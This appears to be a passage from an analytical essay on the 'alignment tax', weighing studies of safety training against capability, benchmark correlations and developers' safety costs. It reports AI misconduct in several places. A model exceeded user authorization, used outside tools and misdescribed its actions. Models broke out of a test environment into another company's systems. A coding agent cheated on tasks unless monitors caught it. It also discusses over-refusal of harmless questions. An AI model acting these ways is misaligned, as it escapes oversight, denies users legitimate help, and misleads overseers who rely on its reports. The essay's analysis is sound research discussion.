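The best-known support for the claim about capable systems is a 2022 study in which safety training improved the performance of large models but reduced that of small ones. In theory, constraints could become either more or less helpful as agents improve. A better learner has less learning error for a constraint to remove, while the pruning error stays. This fits the StepGuard experiment, where a strong agent gained little from a guard and sometimes performed worse with it. But a better learner is also better at exploiting a flawed reward, so a limit that prevents reward hacking could become more useful.

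OpenAI sells coding agents and still asks for safety rules, which counts against the usual argument for leaving safety to developers. That argument is that customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so a safer product should sell better. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI writes that governments should require developers to secure the systems they control, and proposes government interventions to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Incentives wouldn't need shifting if safety already paid for itself. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), also calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI may have other motives too, since rules for every developer would also bind its rivals.

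### An early tax that turned into a bonus

The *alignment tax* is the capability a model loses when its developers make it safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of it, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They gave language models a long prompt with sample conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The prompt made the models' answers better aligned without lowering the performance of large models.

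Bai and colleagues (2022) then tested a stronger intervention in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, training chatbots of several sizes to score well on a reward model of people's preferences. The smallest chatbots got much worse at general language tests. Those with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better at tests that gave no examples, and stayed about the same on tests that began with a few worked examples. The paper calls such improvements *alignment bonuses*.

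Worked examples show a model what sort of answer a test requires. A chatbot that has learned to do what people ask may no longer need them, which would explain why training raises its score most on tests without them. If so, the training made the model's existing abilities easier to use.

Bai and colleagues also trained the chatbots to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so the bonus is not evidence that learning to refuse harmful requests improved anything. They found that the two goals often conflicted.

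Later work found losses in larger models as well. The 2025 survey describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback reduced models' ability to translate, understand a text and answer general questions. The best remedy they tried was *model merging*, which combines the model's parameters from before and after training. It reduced the loss but didn't quite remove it.

### Half the reasoning score for near-perfect refusals

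Researchers have also measured the tax in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary model, Qwen-32B, on worked solutions. They trained it further with five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals.

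They compared two sets of refusals. In DirectRefusal, the model's whole chain of thought is "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, which came from an earlier study, the model reasons at length about the request before it declines. The reasoning tests were competition problems (AIME 2024), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The last column is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that got a harmful answer:

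| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety training lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points with DirectRefusal and 7.1 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen-32B, which never had the reasoning training. Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable.

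The DirectRefusal experiment doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable. Training on DirectRefusal teaches a model both to refuse harmful requests and to think in a single sentence. A model that has learned to think briefly will do worse on competition mathematics. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the same model on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts and ordinary answers. If its mathematics scores fell by as much, the short thoughts would explain the drop.

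Huang and colleagues also don't report how often the retrained models refused harmless questions. Some of the wrong answers on the reasoning tests might be unnecessary refusals. The harmful question they give as an example asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and most people wouldn't count every refusal of a question like that as a gain in safety.

Results for two other reasoning models make it less convincing that a gain in safety requires a fixed loss of capability. Training on SafeChain data lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score from 55.6 to 54.5 percent, a difference of two questions out of 198, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. The same data lowered the score of a third model, LIMO, from 49.5 to 41.4 percent, a difference of 16 questions, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. The extra training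 caused LIMO's loss of capability without making it safer, and a better method might avoid that loss.

Huang and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that the SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled what the smaller DeepSeek model would have written anyway. Training on familiar text changes a model less. But the smaller model also became only a little safer, so the small change may explain both results.

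### Attempts to repair the loss

Several later methods try to make a model safer without harming its reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* applies the idea of familiar text by adapting the safety examples to the model they will train. It also describes RPSA, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the others. Another study it cites found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety data had shorter chains of thought. That is surprising given the DirectRefusal results, although DirectRefusal's one fixed sentence is quite different from a short argument for refusing.

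*SAVeR²* replaces most of the imitation with reinforcement learning. It first trains the model to write out its reasoning about safety, then selects training questions of moderate difficulty and gives the model several rewards that a program can verify. Moderate difficulty matters because this kind of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question, and the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail.

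Huang and colleagues used only imitation, and they note that their result might not carry over to reinforcement learning. The 2025 survey reports that a reinforcement learning method that accounts for the difficulty of examples reduced the tax but, like model merging, left a slight loss. A developer who can choose among these methods should therefore expect to lose far less than 30.9 points, but probably more than zero.

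Training a model to reason can also change how safe it is. In the table above, the reasoning training that produced s1.1-32B raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and concluded that reasoning and self-reflection help safety, because the three safest were all reasoning models. The two findings are compatible. s1.1-32B was trained on worked solutions with no safety examples, whereas the companies behind the three safest models could include safety training at any stage, so those models' high rank doesn't show how much the reasoning itself contributed. The same comparison found that later training and training on another model's outputs may make models less safe.

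### When a safety test measures capability

Even if safety scores and capability scores rise together, the safety tests may partly be capability tests under another name. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked this in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chatbots on 12 capability benchmarks, covering mathematics, medicine, common sense and similar subjects.
2. They rescaled each benchmark to the same mean and spread, and calculated the *first principal component*, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the chatbots differ most. Each chatbot's value on it is its capability score. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation in all the results.
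3. They ranked the chatbots by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100 percent means that the rankings are the same, and −100 percent means that they are reversed. Ren and colleagues turned every safety score around where necessary so that higher always meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
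|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Expert science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
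| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate more strongly with general capability than two capability benchmarks typically do with each other. A company could train a bigger model, watch its score on these tests rise, and present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. Safety and capability benchmarks can be hard to tell apart, as with GPQA, which Huang and colleagues used to measure how much capability a model loses through safety training.

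The formula used to measure a safety property can affect its correlation with capability as much as the choice of property does. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Ren and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates errors in confidence had a correlation of only 20.1 percent.

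The results at the bottom of the table suggest that capable models won't necessarily behave well by themselves. More capable chatbots recognized moral norms better, yet they flattered users more and did worse in MACHIAVELLI. Ren and colleagues warn against generalizing from this contrast between knowledge and conduct, because other tests of conduct might give different results. The figures also cover only chatbots from 2024 or earlier.

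A correlation between models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model safer. Suppose a small model scores 40 for capability and 50 for safety, and a large one scores 80 and 70. Safety training then costs each of them 5 points of capability and adds 10 of safety:

| Model | Capability before → after | Safety before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 → 35 | 50 → 60 |
| Large | 80 → 75 | 70 → 80 |

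The more capable model is the safer one both before and after safety training, but the training made each model less capable. Safety and capability can therefore be highly correlated across models, which is the kind of correlation *Safetywashing* measures, even when the alignment tax is large.

### When an accident is also a failure

Most of the clear gains in robots and tool-using agents come from tasks where an accident also means failure. A spaceship that hits a wall never reaches its target, and an assistant that cancels the wrong ticket fails its customer. Critics can fairly object that these gains are weak evidence about deception or misuse, where the harmful act may be what completes the task.

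The same guardrail can help in one setting and hurt in another. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 tasks and would take a forbidden action in 100 of them. A guardrail blocks all 100 actions, and the agent finishes half of those tasks another way. The guardrail also wrongly stops 27 (3 percent) of the other 900 tasks.

The same guardrail can raise or lower the number of tasks an agent completes, depending on what the forbidden action does to the task. If the action always ruins the task, the agent completes 900 tasks without the guardrail and $873 + 50 = 923$ with it, a gain of 23. If the action would have completed the task, the agent completes all 1,000 without the guardrail and the same 923 with it, a loss of 77.

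GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September 2026, seems to belong to the second kind. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026) says the model didn't always describe its actions accurately, and sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized and tried to use outside tools. An agent that ignores the limits of its authority has more ways to finish a job, so a test that counts only finished jobs would favor it.

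Constraints can improve task performance even when an agent deceives people, so the objection is too strong if it rules this out. The Qwen Team's penalty for shortcuts, described earlier, produced a coding model that solved more tasks honestly. The gain depended on monitoring that could distinguish honest solutions from fake ones, because cheating counted as a task failure only once someone noticed it. When nobody can detect the deception, the deceptive agent keeps the higher score.

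Misuse is a harder case because the person giving the task wants the harm. If someone asks for help breaking into a bank's computers, a refusal fails the task from that person's point of view, and better monitoring or training can't change that.

### Removing a skill on purpose

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot accepted a loss of this kind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. A guardrail on Moonshot's servers wouldn't protect against someone who runs the model elsewhere, so the company tried to limit what the model had learned.

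Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it is unusual for a company launching a model to describe how it deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws.

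The predecessor, Kimi K3, had shown why a company might worry. The US standards agency NIST reports that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits when American and British government institutes tested it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Moonshot reports Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores with and without the material, which provides the unconstrained baseline that many robot experiments lack. Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the hacking test, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The finished model is still much better at hacking than K3, which scored only 33 percent. The removal reduced the improvement over K3 by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

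On this test, safety and capability can't go together, because the purpose was to lower the score. The loss also affects some people with good reasons to want the skill, such as security testers who look for flaws to fix them.

The side effects on other skills are harder to judge. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic computer tasks, according to its launch page, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. So the model stayed close to the best in ordinary technical work, but the removal may still have lowered its score. A developer could measure the side effect by giving the versions with and without the cyberattack material the same tests of ordinary programming.

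### Why the disputed constraints are the costly ones

Even if most safety constraints are profitable, the ones people argue about may not be. Suppose 70 of 100 possible constraints increase a developer's profit and 30 reduce it. Developers adopt the 70 voluntarily, so the remaining disputes with regulators or the public are all about the 30. Most constraints are profitable in this example, but that is no reason to let developers decide whether to adopt the other 30.

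This argument assumes that developers know which constraints improve performance, and sometimes they don't. Oh and colleagues suspect that the lack of a formal guarantee led people to believe, wrongly, that filters limit a robot's performance. If engineers leave a filter out of training for that reason, research can persuade them to use it without a law. Studies of constraints that improve performance are therefore useful even if they don't settle any political dispute.

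The argument also assumes that the company that accepts a constraint gets the benefit. As with the catch limit on fishing boats, that can depend on whether the others are bound too. An AI company delayed by a safety rule can lose customers, although all companies might prefer a world in which everyone followed the rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for this. It says the company will not deploy a model with high-risk capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, but it also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

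Recent statements from OpenAI give an idea of how much some safety constraints can hold back AI development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's response after its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It said that stronger isolation for its research computers brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

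OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed amount of computing power, it can run them only $1/1.2 \approx 83$ percent as much. Automatic detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

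Benchmark scores don't measure these losses. A model released three months late may be as capable as it would have been, or more so, but the developer has lost time, computing power and perhaps its lead over competitors. Those losses create pressure to skimp on safety.

OpenAI's figures also don't account for what would have happened without the safeguards. An accident caused some of the pauses, and weaker safeguards might have led to more accidents and longer pauses. In another case, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after it caused incidents during long tasks. The company then built tests from those incidents and found that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behavior in actual use. A full account would credit such measures with the accidents they prevent, but nobody can observe how many there would have been.

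OpenAI and Moonshot both took on costs, so developers sometimes adopt constraints that don't pay for themselves. The Moonshot case in particular shows that a company may adopt an expensive constraint even when no law requires it. Developers may act out of conscience, fear of a scandal, or the expectation that governments will step in. It is less certain how far they will go under competition, and OpenAI's exception for careless rivals suggests that it expects competition to matter.

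### When safety work also adds to the risk

If safety work makes a system more capable, it can increase the harm the system does. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable AI systems cause fewer random accidents but could do more damage if someone malicious uses them. For example, training a model to protect computer systems also teaches it much of what it needs to attack them. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how AI can help defenders find and fix weaknesses in software, and how the same abilities can help criminals steal passwords and speed up attacks.

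Greater safety can also lead people to use a system more, which can increase the total number of accidents. Suppose a guardrail halves an agent's accident rate, from 2 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000, and a company responds by running the agent on 30,000 tasks instead of 10,000. Accidents rise from 20 to 30, even though each task is safer. The accidents may also be more serious if the company starts using the agent for payroll as well as scheduling.

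The total number of accidents rises if use grows by a larger factor than the accident rate falls. Whether that happens depends on why people limited their use of the agent before. If they mainly feared accidents, use of a safer agent could grow quickly. If the company already used the agent for everything it could, the guardrail would halve the accidents.

Extra use can also replace a more dangerous alternative. If a rival's agent with 3 accidents per 1,000 tasks would otherwise have done the 20,000 additional tasks, the change cuts the two agents' combined accidents from 80 to 30. The argument is therefore a reason to count total harm as well as harm per task, but not a reason to leave out a guardrail.

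Ren and colleagues propose that safety research should aim for *differential* progress, meaning safety improvements beyond those that come with greater capability anyway. By that standard, a method that raises both safety and capability scores by the usual amount adds little, since the next larger model would have done the same. A method that makes a model more honest but slightly less capable would count as progress, even though it goes against the claim that safety and capability improve together.
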